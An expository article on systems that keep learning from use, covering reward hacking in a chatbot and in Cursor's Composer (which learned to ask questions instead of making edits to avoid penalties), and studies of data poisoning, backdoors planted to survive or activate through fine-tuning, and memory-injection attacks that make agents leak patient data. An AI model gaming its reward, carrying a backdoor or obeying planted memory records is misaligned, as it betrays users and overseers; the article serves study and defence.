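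Users tend to leave a heart when they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The reward model learned this pattern, and the chatbot version trained with the highest weight on hearts began to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes in every reply. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. The users' hearts were sincere, so reward hacking doesn't require false labels. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals.

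*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also trained models on user conversations, but from a fixed collection. Its authors expect larger gains from a model that keeps learning from its own users. Cursor has built such a loop, and Jain explains why it has to be fast. Its method, the policy gradient, moves the weights θ along the average of

R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s, θ)

where s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model does, π is the probability of doing it and R is the reward. This average is correct only if the current model chose the actions. After each step, the old data comes from a slightly different model, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect reactions to it before it can take another proper step.

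The reward also determines how cautious the model becomes. In a simplified version of the scheme for Tab, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If users accept with probability p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 25%. At p = 0.4 the average is +0.15, and at p = 0.1 it is −0.15, so the model learns to show nothing in the second case. A click only makes what the model did more or less likely, without showing what the right edit would have been.

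For Composer, Jackson and colleagues report that code edits stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often after this training, and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These are the company's own figures, without margins of error, but they come from A/B tests on real users. The training also taught Composer to avoid penalties by asking questions instead of attempting risky edits, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. The share of replies with edits fell steeply until the engineers noticed and changed the reward.

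### Adaptive Continual Memory

*Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (Prabhu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of a memory against trained weights. It introduced Adaptive Continual Memory (ACM), which stores every labelled image and classifies new ones with kNN. An image-recognition network with frozen weights computes the embeddings. A small additional network, trained on an early part of the data and then also frozen, shortens them from 2,048 numbers to 256.

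The experiments used two collections of photographs, in the order people had uploaded them. One has 39 million photographs, each labelled as coming from one of 712 places. The other has 580,000 photographs of 10,788 landmarks. The competing methods trained the network itself, using replay, distillation or penalties on changing the weights. All could replay any earlier image, but had computing power for only about one gradient step per batch.

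ACM was more accurate than the best of these methods on the next images in the stream, by 35 percentage points for landmarks and 5 for places. It led by about 20 points on both when tested on images from the whole period, which shows how much a method has retained. The trained networks forgot almost everything on the larger collection. Unlimited storage barely helped them, because with so few training steps they could revisit only a tiny part of what they had stored.

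ACM was also cheaper to update. Training the replay method on the 39 million images cost over $2,000, while storing the images cost about $100. However, ACM took longer to produce each answer, because searching 40 million stored examples added 5 to 8 milliseconds to the network's roughly 10.

When the researchers removed kNN and classified images with the small frozen network alone, accuracy on the landmarks fell by 20 to 30 points. But that network learned nothing during the stream, so the drop shows that updating helps, not that kNN is better than other ways of updating. A better comparison is with methods that also kept learning from the same frozen features, such as class means and incremental logistic regression. ACM beat the best of these by 10 points for landmarks and 20 for places.

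### Objections and later comparisons

ACM assumes that the true label arrives after every prediction. Prabhu and colleagues consider it a strength that the memory adapts to a single example and never forgets it, but if labels are unverified, the memory will adapt to a wrong label just as quickly and keep it. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how ACM would perform on user feedback.

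The order of the photographs also made the test easier than it looked, because people often upload several pictures of the same place in a row. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested a classifier that ignores the image and repeats the last label. It was right on 50% of the landmark photographs, where random guessing would score 0.01%. For places, repeating the most common of the last ten labels scored 17%. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) describes the same problem with bursts of same-category images.

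This probably favoured ACM over the methods that trained the network. ACM received each label before it saw the next image, while those methods had to classify a batch of 64 or 128 images before they received any of that batch's labels. Much of ACM's 35-point lead on landmarks may come from this difference.

Hammoud and colleagues also built a method that trains only the last layer of a network, using just the latest images. Its accuracy was 82% on the next landmark image but only 5% on test images from the whole stream. They therefore proposed measuring accuracy on images that arrive after the run of identical labels has ended. For landmarks, that meant 256 images later, and for places, 16,384. By this measure, methods that replayed a random selection of all past images did far better than those that trained only on the latest ones.

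An operator who tracks accuracy by comparing each prediction with the label that follows can make the same mistake. During a spam campaign, a filter that has just been updated on a hundred reported copies will score well on the next hundred, but that score is weak evidence of how well it handles the rest of the mail.

When Prabhu and colleagues repeated their comparison with the new measure, ACM still led the other frozen-feature methods, but by only 5 to 10 points. Hammoud and colleagues compared ACM with trained networks and got more mixed results. With enough computing power for one update per batch, ACM had the best accuracy for landmarks, at 29%, but two methods that trained the whole network were more accurate for places, at around 13%. With more computing power, the best trained networks reached 38% for landmarks, using ten updates per batch, and 16% for places, using five. ACM's advantage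 therefore depends on the task and on how much computation is available.

A memory's performance depends even more on its embeddings, since it can't separate inputs that the embedding model places together. *Integrating kNN with Foundation Models for Adaptable and Privacy-Aware Image Classification* (Doerrich, Archut and colleagues, 2024) combined kNN with DINOv2, a large image model trained on 142 million images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this reached 88.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% for kNN using the same stored examples but embeddings from an older network.

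On medical images, the more accurate method depended on the disease. For pneumonia in children's chest X-rays, kNN was right 89.9% of the time and a network trained for the task 98.1%, so kNN made about five times as many errors. For skin lesions, kNN was right 69.8% of the time and the trained network 62.1%. An operator can't tell in advance which case applies, but can find out with little effort by testing kNN on a few hundred trusted examples before building either system.

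### Choosing between a memory and training

A memory suits corrections that must take effect immediately and apply to similar inputs, such as reports of a phishing campaign that will end within a day. Training suits tasks where the embeddings miss something important, as they apparently did with the X-rays, and where there are enough examples to average out errors in individual labels. Training is also the more natural choice for changing how a model writes or when it stays silent, because these changes should apply to inputs unlike any stored example.

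An operator can combine both methods by storing corrections as they arrive, retraining the embedding model every few months on examples that people have checked, and then recomputing the stored embeddings.

| | Storing examples | Training the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a correction | Can affect the very next answer | Takes effect after training and release, which takes hours even at Cursor |
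| Reach of one example | Only inputs that have it among their k nearest neighbours | Potentially any input, including very different ones |
| Forgetting | None from adding examples, though newer neighbours can outvote old ones and clean-up rules can delete them | Likely unless the operator uses replay or another remedy, and often still present with one |
| Generalisation | Limited by what the frozen embeddings can distinguish | Can learn new features, given enough examples and computation |
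| Cost per query | Computing the embedding plus a search that slows as the memory grows | Running the model once, however many examples it has learned from |
| Traceability | The operator can list the examples that voted and delete any of them | The weights keep no record of which examples led to an answer |

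## What bad examples do to continually trained weights

An operator can't delete a bad example from a model that has already trained on it, but later training keeps changing the same weights. Correct examples that arrive later may undo the damage or leave it untouched. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) identifies the attacks for which an operator can guarantee that the damage fades.

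In their setting, data arrives in rounds. In each round the operator chooses weights that fit the new data but stay close to the old weights, using a penalty like the one in EWC. An attacker who knows the current weights and the new data can alter inputs and labels in some of the rounds. Hu and Duan classify attacks by frequency, size and direction:

- An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned rounds grows in proportion to the total, and infrequent if it stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs.
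- It is bounded if the size of the change allowed in each poisoned round grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and unbounded otherwise.
- It is shifted if the changes push the data in some direction on average. It is non-shifted if they average out to zero, so that the attacker only adds noise.

| Frequency | Size | Direction | Can the operator guarantee that the error shrinks to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
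| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Shifted or non-shifted | No |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shifted or non-shifted | Yes, by detecting and discarding bad rounds |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Yes |

A "no" in the table means that for some problems no choice of penalty works, not that every attack of that kind succeeds.

### A steady push in one direction

Hu and Duan prove the negative results with a model that has a single weight and has to learn a single number from noisy labels. After each round the new weight is

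wₜ = cₜwₜ₋₁ + (1 − cₜ)yₜ

where yₜ is the label that has just arrived and cₜ, between 0 and 1, is larger the more strongly the penalty holds on to the old weight. Suppose the right answer is 10, the weight starts at 0, and an attacker adds 3 to every label. After T rounds the weight is, on average,

13 − 13 × (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_T)

If every c is 0.5, the weight reaches 12.99 after ten rounds. If every c is 0.99, it reaches only 1.24, but with honest labels it would have reached only 0.96. A penalty strong enough to permanently keep out the 3 the attacker added would also stop the model from ever learning the correct value of 10.

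Frequent poisoning with shifted labels can produce the same data as a real distribution shift. If the right answer had really risen from 10 to 13, the operator would have received the same labels, and 13 would be correct. The operator can tell the two cases apart only with outside evidence, such as labels from a trusted reviewer.

The attacker doesn't have to corrupt every round. Adding 3 to one label in ten raises the mean label by 0.3, and more data with the same share of altered labels doesn't reduce that error. A median would shift less, but the theorem covers only methods that update through a weight penalty, so how well other methods could do remains an open question.

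Noise without a direction is easier to deal with because it averages out. If an attacker typically changes each label by 10, up as often as down, the average of 10,000 labels is typically off by only 0.1. Averaging fails if the attacker can keep increasing the noise over the rounds. For bounded noise, Hu and Duan also derive a penalty that adds protection where noise would do the most harm. In a special case, they prove a better error bound for this penalty than for an EWC-like one.

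### Comparing the two latest updates

An infrequent attack can be as large as the attacker likes, so the operator has to find the poisoned rounds and discard them. The obvious method, looking for rounds in which the weights moved unusually far, can also flag the honest rounds that repair the damage. Suppose the single weight is at 10, c is 0.5, and one poisoned label of 40 arrives among honest labels of 10. The poisoned label moves the weight by 15, to 25. The next two honest labels move it back by 7.5 and then 3.75, to 13.75. An operator who blocked every large move might block these repairs, leaving the damage in place.

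Hu and Duan's task-to-task check avoids this by combining the last two changes to the weights so that the effect of everything before them cancels out. With a single weight, the resulting score is the gap between the two latest labels. It is 30 when the poisoned label arrives, 30 again for the next label if the operator does nothing, and then 0. The operator flags any score far above the recent average. Since the score doesn't show which of the two rounds was bad, the operator discards both and returns to the weights from before them, which can mean losing an honest round.

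With this check, the proven limit on the final error grows with the square of the number of poisoned rounds and shrinks inversely with the total number of rounds. If there were ten times as many poisoned rounds, keeping the same limit would take a hundred times as many total rounds. The full method must also store tables whose size is the square of the number of weights, about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ entries for a model with 1.3 billion weights. Large models need an approximation whose storage grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

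Hu and Duan tested the check on two image collections. They split each into 100 rounds and poisoned ten of the rounds at random, and the check caught every attack. On one collection, where they trained only the last layer of a pre-trained network, accuracy stayed stable under attack, so an operator watching accuracy alone could have missed the poisoning. A replay method resisted these occasional attacks better than an ordinary weight penalty, because the clean examples it replayed limited how far the model shifted. The replay method did much worse under frequent noise.

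The convergence proofs cover only linear regression with altered labels, and they assume that the right answer never changes. The guarantee for infrequent attacks doesn't cover a spammer who supplies a steady share of all reports, and one who raised the labels by 0.01 a round would leave gaps too small to distinguish from ordinary noise. The negative results are therefore probably more relevant than the guarantee to systems that learn from the public.

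### Poisoning a language model through votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who tries to plant false content in a chatbot as an ordinary user, controlling the prompts and the votes but not writing the answers. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the answer when the model picks the false one.

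The random choice matters because, in preference training, the attacker can reward the false statement only if the model sometimes writes it, and the vote would teach the model little if it always did. Current models follow such a request fairly well. GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer in 43% of attempts and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B in 47%.

For the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on 2,000 rated answers. Of these, 200 were poisoned and 1,800 came from a public collection of preference data. The training method, KTO, makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely. The researchers checked the results on Qwen2.5-7B. For comparison, they tested an attacker who could write the poisoned training examples directly.

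| What the attacker planted | Attacker's access | False or insecure option chosen out of two | Appeared in answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented things | Writes training examples | 97% | 93% |
| Facts about invented things | Prompts and votes | 51% to 65% | Not at this volume |
| False financial news | Prompts and votes | 80.7% | Not at this volume |
| Insecure code | Prompts and votes | 53% | 60% |

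The higher figure for invented things comes from adding the question the attacker cared about to the end of each poisoned prompt. Before training, the model chose the false option 5% of the time for invented things and 34% of the time for financial news.

A model that guessed on the two-option questions would choose the false option half the time, so a rise from 5% to 51% shows that the model lost its preference for the truth, not that it adopted the false claim. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented things or the news, the model went back to its original answers. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false content in only 16% of its answers.

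Insecure code is the more worrying case. The researchers taught the model to switch off the check that a website's security certificate is genuine, and it did so in 60% of its open-ended solutions. They suggest that making a model prefer something it already knows how to do is easier than making it accept a new fact, so an attacker might do more harm by encouraging bad habits than by teaching it false facts.

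The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed after the attacks, so an operator who checked only general ability before releasing an update would see nothing wrong.

The strength of the attack depends on the training method. The researchers repeated it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They call the effect comparable but report figures of only 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open ones.

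The experiment also simulates the feedback system instead of attacking a real one. The researchers assembled the poisoned data themselves, in the form an attacker's votes would produce. A real operator might limit the votes from each account or remove near-identical prompts, and 200 variations on one odd request should be easy to find if they come from one user. The study is good evidence that votes can change what a model writes, but not that a single user could do this to a commercial chatbot.

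### Does more honest data dilute the poison?

In results from Hillel and colleagues, a model trained on 100 poisoned examples about financial news among 10,000 ordinary ones chose the false option 73% of the time. This is discouraging for operators of large systems who hope that a few hundred bad examples will have little effect among millions of good ones.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the same hope on a much larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on as much as 260 billion tokens of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each of these documents contained a trigger immediately followed by gibberish, to plant a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

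The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. It worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the backdoor was about equally effective in both.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, and varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A curve they fitted to the results implies that a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in the smallest dataset and about 20 in the largest. They warn that other curves would also fit, so these numbers are rough. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and a trigger that made it answer in German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success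 rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes tested.

A small model shows why honest data may fail to dilute a backdoor. Suppose a logistic filter gives a certain kind of spam a 2% chance of being good mail, and its weight for an unusual reference number starts at 0. An attacker adds the number to ten spam messages of this kind and gets them labelled as good mail. With a step size of 0.5 and the other weights held fixed, these ten examples raise the probability above 50% for any spam of this kind that contains the number. Honest messages don't contain the number, so their gradient for its weight is zero, and training on a million of them would not change the weight.

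Large networks don't keep a separate weight for each trigger, so honest training can disturb a backdoor. But Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results. They suggest that the poisoned examples all change the model in the same direction, while most honest feedback concerns other things and doesn't counteract that change.

Honest examples dilute bad ones when both bear on the same answer. In the single-weight model, adding 3 to one label in a thousand moves the average by 0.003. An attacker who wants to make a filter generally worse therefore has to add more bad examples as the honest data grows, while one who wants a backdoor may not need to. A nearest-neighbour memory has much the same weakness, since eight well-placed examples can overturn a vote of 15 neighbours, however large the memory is.

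Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can write whole training documents or fine-tuning examples. Someone who can only click "not spam" has less control, so the figure of 250 doesn't carry over directly to user feedback. Still, the finding means that a low estimated share of poison is weak reassurance. If an audit shows that at most 0.1% of a million training examples are bad, there could still be as many as a thousand bad examples.

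### What later clean training removes

Backdoors can fade when the model continues training on clean data, but the rate varies widely. Souly and colleagues planted the German trigger in a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights, then continued its ordinary training without poison for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly but didn't disappear. Its decline also depended on how the researchers had spread the poison over the earlier steps, though they couldn't find a simple rule for the relationship.

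Clean data countered the attack better in the Llama fine-tuning experiments. When all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean ones afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

Clean data that directly targets the bad behaviour works much faster. The researchers trained two poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training that teaches a model not to do what the backdoor makes it do. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero.

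These examples didn't contain the trigger, so the operator wouldn't have to know it. But the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to remove, and an operator who doesn't suspect a backdoor has no reason to choose the right examples. Souly and colleagues also point out that they didn't test whether backdoors survive the full training that a commercial model goes through, and that earlier studies disagree about this.

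### Attacks designed for repeated updates

The backdoors in these experiments weren't designed to survive further training. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, found that existing backdoor attacks don't work on models that keep learning, because the weights change too much as new data arrives. They then built two attacks that persist as the model continues to train.

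One attack plants a backdoor during a single training round, in the parts of the network that change least afterwards. The other subtly changes how the system computes its loss over several rounds. Both attacks stayed effective with several continual-learning methods and various triggers, and both got past existing defences, including SentiNet and I-BAU. Only the single-round attack seems close to what an outsider might do with bad data, since someone who just submits examples can't change how the operator computes the loss.

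Methods that prevent forgetting may also help a backdoor survive. A weight penalty protects the weights that mattered for earlier data, so it may protect a backdoor if some of that data was poisoned. Replay can preserve a backdoor if a poisoned example gets into the store of old examples, because the model then trains on it repeatedly.

An attacker may instead want the model to forget. Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023), in *BrainWash*, altered the newest round of data so that training on it damaged what the model had learned earlier. Their attacker has the trained model and the clean data from the latest round, but none of the older data, and doesn't know which method the operator uses against forgetting. The attack works in three steps:

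1. The attacker uses the model itself to reconstruct rough substitutes for the older data.
2. The attacker searches for changes to the new data that would raise the model's error on those substitutes after training.
3. The operator trains on the altered data, and the model gets worse at its earlier tasks.

Abbasi and colleagues tested this attack on three datasets, against five methods that rely on weight penalties, and report that it was effective. In a "cautious" version, the attacker also keeps accuracy high on clean data from the newest round. An operator who tests an update only on recent data would see good results while the model loses older abilities.

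### Poison spread over several stages

A backdoor that clean training has disabled may still leave traces that a later attack can use. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this in four language models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, fine-tuning each model on example answers and then training it on people's preferences between answers.

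The fine-tuning data contained 4,500 examples of refusals to harmful requests. When the researchers added a trigger phrase to 2% of these requests (90 examples) and replaced the refusals with harmful answers, the model complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the phrase. Preference training on clean data then reduced that rate to nearly zero, so an operator who tested the model at that point would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

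The result changed when the preference data was poisoned too:

| Poisoned refusals in fine-tuning | Poisoned pairs in preference training (DPO) | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

These figures are for the smallest model. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker does better by splitting a fixed number of poisoned examples between the stages. But the gain from 92.8% to 100% is modest, and the percentages refer to two different datasets, so 0.5% of one plus 1% of the other isn't the same number of examples as 1.5% of the second. The last row is better evidence that the stages interact. Fine-tuning poison had no effect after clean preference training, but it contributed to a 60.8% success rate when a few preference pairs were also bad.

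The interaction was clearer when the researchers replaced DPO with reinforcement learning from a reward model. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect by itself, and the same was true of poisoning the fine-tuning data. Doing both restored the backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest one.

Clean training between poisoned stages can prevent this. When Sanderson and colleagues ran a clean round of DPO between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned reinforcement learning, it largely suppressed the backdoor, and the later poisoning didn't restore it. A backdoor planted during the DPO round was more likely to survive.

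A system that updates every few hours gives an attacker many chances to add poisoned examples with the same trigger. This study didn't include hundreds of small updates, so it's unclear whether the clean data between them would usually cancel the poison's effect. But the results show that testing each batch separately can miss an attack that depends on several batches.

### Harmful behaviour that appears after clean fine-tuning

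An operator can also activate a hidden attack by training on entirely good deployment data, such as maths problems. In dormant poisoning, the attacker changes a model before publishing it so that it behaves safely at first and becomes harmful only after someone fine-tunes it.

*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack method developed by Gloaguen and colleagues. The attacker simulates a few steps of ordinary fine-tuning and adjusts the original weights so that the model behaves normally before those steps and harmfully after them. The attacker also adds random noise to the weights during this process so that the harmful behaviour will still appear if the real fine-tuning differs from the simulation.

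Lee and colleagues extended the attack to agents, models that act by calling tools or operating a screen. After harmless fine-tuning, an affected agent asked to email a schedule might also send the user's private data to a third party. In the worst case, the agents took harmful actions 93.9% of the time. One model could contain several kinds of hidden harmful behaviour, and the same harmless fine-tuning activated them together.

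This attacker never touches the deployment data, so checking that data more carefully wouldn't help. Lee and colleagues propose checking the updates instead. Before fine-tuning, while the model still behaves safely, the operator records its responses to a set of harmful requests. The system then previews each gradient step and adds a penalty if the step would make the model less likely to give those safe responses, or would make it give them to harmless versions of the requests too.

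The defence reduced harmful answers by language models from as much as 92.5% to at most 2.0%. It also reduced harmful actions by agents, but the rate was still as high as 14.2%. It relies on the operator having suitable harmful requests to test.

Image models have a similar problem. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes several attacks that stay hidden until someone fine-tunes an image encoder, a network that turns images into embeddings. Earlier versions, it notes, often needed the new data to resemble the old data or part of the network to stay frozen. The paper studies an attack on encoders whose operators train all the weights. Such an attack would stay inactive if an operator used a downloaded encoder for a nearest-neighbour memory without ever training it, but might activate if the operator retrained the encoder every few months.

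### Models that adapt to unlabelled inputs

Some models adjust to unlabeled inputs as they process them, so an attacker can influence a model just by submitting inputs. One common method is to measure each feature relative to its average in the current batch. Suppose a filter gives each message a score, subtracts the batch average and treats anything above zero as spam. In a batch with two spam messages that score 6 and eight ordinary ones that score 1, the average is 2 and the filter catches both spam messages. If an attacker adds five messages that score 20, the average rises to 8, and the filter catches those five but lets the original two through. This error ends with the batch unless the system carries its averages forward. Another method adjusts the weights to make the model more confident in its own predictions, which can do lasting damage. If the model wrongly gives a spam message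 a 60% chance of being good mail, the adjustment raises that figure. An attacker can look for messages that the model gets slightly wrong and submit many similar ones, so that the adjustments reinforce the mistake.

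## Updating a language-model agent through its stored experience

Language-model agents can also learn from use while their weights stay fixed. EHRAgent, for example, answers clinicians' questions about electronic health records by writing code that searches the database. Suppose a doctor asks how long a patient's last stay in intensive care was:

1. The system retrieves the four stored records whose questions are most similar to the new one.
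2. It puts those questions, and the code the agent wrote for them, into the model's prompt as examples.
3. The model writes code for the new question, and the system runs it.
4. In some versions, a person or another model judges whether the result is right.
5. The system stores the question and the code as a new record, or discards them.

Retrieval works much as in kNN, usually by comparing embeddings, but the answer isn't decided by a vote. The model reads the retrieved records and may follow any of them, so one record can decide the answer even if the others point elsewhere. An operator therefore can't prove an answer safe by counting votes. A false "not spam" label only makes similar messages look like good mail, whereas a record can contain an instruction, such as to look up one patient's data under another patient's number.

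### Errors that spread without an attacker

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested EHRAgent and two other agents, one that plans a car's path and one that identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. Each agent did between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This is useful if the stored output was right, but if it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error, and the new wrong output can then enter the memory and cause errors in later tasks.

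A simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose an agent retrieves one record per task and stores every result. It makes an error 10% of the time if the retrieved record is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. In the long run, the share of wrong records e satisfies

e = 0.1(1 − e) + 0.8e

which gives e = 1/3. An agent that would make 10% errors with a perfect memory ends up making 33%. If a check removes half of the wrong results before storage and none of the right ones, the long-run error rate falls to about 16%.

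Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding records, starting each agent with 100 or 180 examples:

| Rule | Health records: accuracy | Driving: success rate | Network attacks: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Store every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Store results that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Store results that match the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

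Two of the agents did clearly worse when they added every record to memory than when they added none. The health agent was three times as accurate with 1,012 selected records as with 2,411 unselected ones. Having a language model check the records nearly doubled the health agent's accuracy compared with adding none, but made the driving agent perform worse. The last row simulates human review by comparing each result with the right answer. Real reviewers make mistakes, so an operator should expect worse results than that row shows.

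Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting a record if the agent had, on average, done badly on the tasks where it used that record, much as IB3 drops stored examples with a poor history. When each task was judged correctly, this raised the health agent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% and the network agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. They attribute the gain to removing records that looked similar to new tasks but were poor guides to them. When a language model judged the tasks, the same rule lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. An inaccurate judge can therefore do harm both by letting wrong records in and by causing good ones to be deleted.

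### Successes that the system judges itself

An agent in use rarely has a known right answer to check its work against, so some recent systems use a language model to judge whether the agent succeeded. These systems store short lessons instead of the full history of each task.

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, had a language model label each attempt as a success or a failure, without access to the right answer. The model then wrote strategies based on the successes and warnings based on the failures, and the system retrieved these for similar tasks. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, the success rate rose as follows:

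| Model | Without memory | With ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |

The judging model affected only what the agent learned, and the benchmark's own checks determined these scores. Adding lessons from failures improved results on the shopping tasks, where Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. When the researchers added failures to an older method that stores routines from successful attempts, its success rate fell from 44.4% to 42.2%.

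The judge was right about only 72.7% of the shopping attempts. To find out how much these errors mattered, Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of varying accuracy by flipping correct verdicts at random. The agent did about equally well with judges that were 70% to 90% accurate, and best with a perfect one.

This seems to conflict with the damage that a weak judge caused in the 2025 study of memory management. One likely reason for the difference is that a general lesson, such as to check every page of search results, can be sound even if it came from a failed attempt, whereas wrong code is a bad example to copy. The simulation was also easier than real use because it flipped judgments at random. A real judge probably makes the same mistake on similar tasks, and retrieval by similarity then puts those wrong lessons together in one prompt.

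Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, kept a "playbook" of short entries and counted how often each had helped or harmed. One copy of a model attempted the task, a second worked out what went well or badly, and a third turned this into new entries. They tested the method on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. The average score rose from 42.4% to 56.1% without right answers to learn from, and to 59.5% when the researchers first built up the playbook on training tasks. The system could check whether its code ran successfully, which was better evidence than its own opinion.

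Without such a signal, results were less reliable. When the system had to choose among 139 labels for items in financial documents, learning without correct answers lowered its accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%, while learning with them raised it to 76.7%. In a test of financial calculations, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 78.5% even without correct answers, perhaps because a model can check a calculation more easily than a choice of label. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method depends critically on the quality of feedback.

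Each entry in a playbook that grows in the prompt can also affect more tasks than a retrieved record can. Like a bad gradient step, a bad entry can affect tasks that are nothing like the one it came from.

A model that rewrites its whole memory after each task can lose most of it at once. In a test of an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, one rewrite cut the memory from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without any memory. Agentic Context Engineering avoids this by adding and editing individual entries.

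### Records planted by outsiders

Early attacks on agent memories required access that few outsiders had, both to the memory and to users' queries. According to *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), AgentPoison (2024) assumed that the attacker could write directly to the memory, and its planted records took effect when a query contained a trigger.

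MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues, requires only an ordinary account on a system whose users share one memory. The attacker submits questions that lead the agent itself to write false records, such as records that answer questions about one patient with another patient's data. When another user later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves these records and may follow them.

They tested the attack on EHRAgent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. For each target, the attacker submitted 10 or 15 queries. On average, 98.2% of these produced a false record, and the agents then followed the false reasoning on 76.8% of later queries about the target. The second figure ranged from 57.0% on one health database to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o. Average performance on unrelated queries fell by less than two percentage points for the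 health and shopping agents, and by ten points for the question-answering agent.

The shopping agent stored a task only if the user confirmed that the agent had carried it out correctly. This is a sensible check against honest errors, because the user is in a good position to judge the result, but it fails if the user is the attacker.

An attacker may not need an account. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) discusses attacks through tools, in which an agent saves false content during its normal work. For example, an agent that searches the web can store instructions from a malicious page and act on them later.

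Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, used 1,227 test cases and ten models to compare the effects of false content that reached an agent's memory through a user's messages, a tool's output or another agent's messages. Without a defence, the agents did what the attacker wanted in 62.6% of cases. Tool outputs and messages from other agents did more damage than users' messages. Newer models were not safer, since GPT-5 had the highest rate (66.9%) and GPT-4o the lowest (54.7%). Agents were most vulnerable when the memory system stored text intact, and less so when it broke the text into separate facts, which diluted the false content.

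All these rates come from test systems, so they don't measure how often people attack agents in use. *When Agents Remember Too Much* cites recent incidents involving Meta's customer-support chat agents as evidence that false information can manipulate an agent, but does not attribute the incidents to stored memories. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a systematic study of these attacks, cites a report titled *Manipulating AI memory for profit*. A commercial motive is plausible, because the attack on the shopping agent steered requests for one product towards another.

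### When the memory already holds genuine records

The attacks in the MINJA study faced little competition. The memories started with at most four records, and other users added 30 or 50 genuine queries while the attack was under way. When Dong and colleagues varied the number of genuine queries from 25 to 100, the effect depended on the task:

| Task | Attack success with 25 genuine queries | With 100 |
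|---|---|---|
| Health records, MIMIC-III database | 68.9% | 31.1% |
| Health records, eICU database | 95.6% | 88.9% |
| Shopping | 98.9% | 97.8% |

None of the genuine queries concerned the target. They may still have helped on MIMIC-III because its questions are short and differ little from patient to patient, so records about other patients could take the place of the false ones.

Genuine records about the target seem to protect it much better. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack with only two attack queries at a time. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 52.9% against Llama-3.1-8B. When it started with six genuine records, two of them about the target patient, the success rates fell to 6.7% and zero, respectively.

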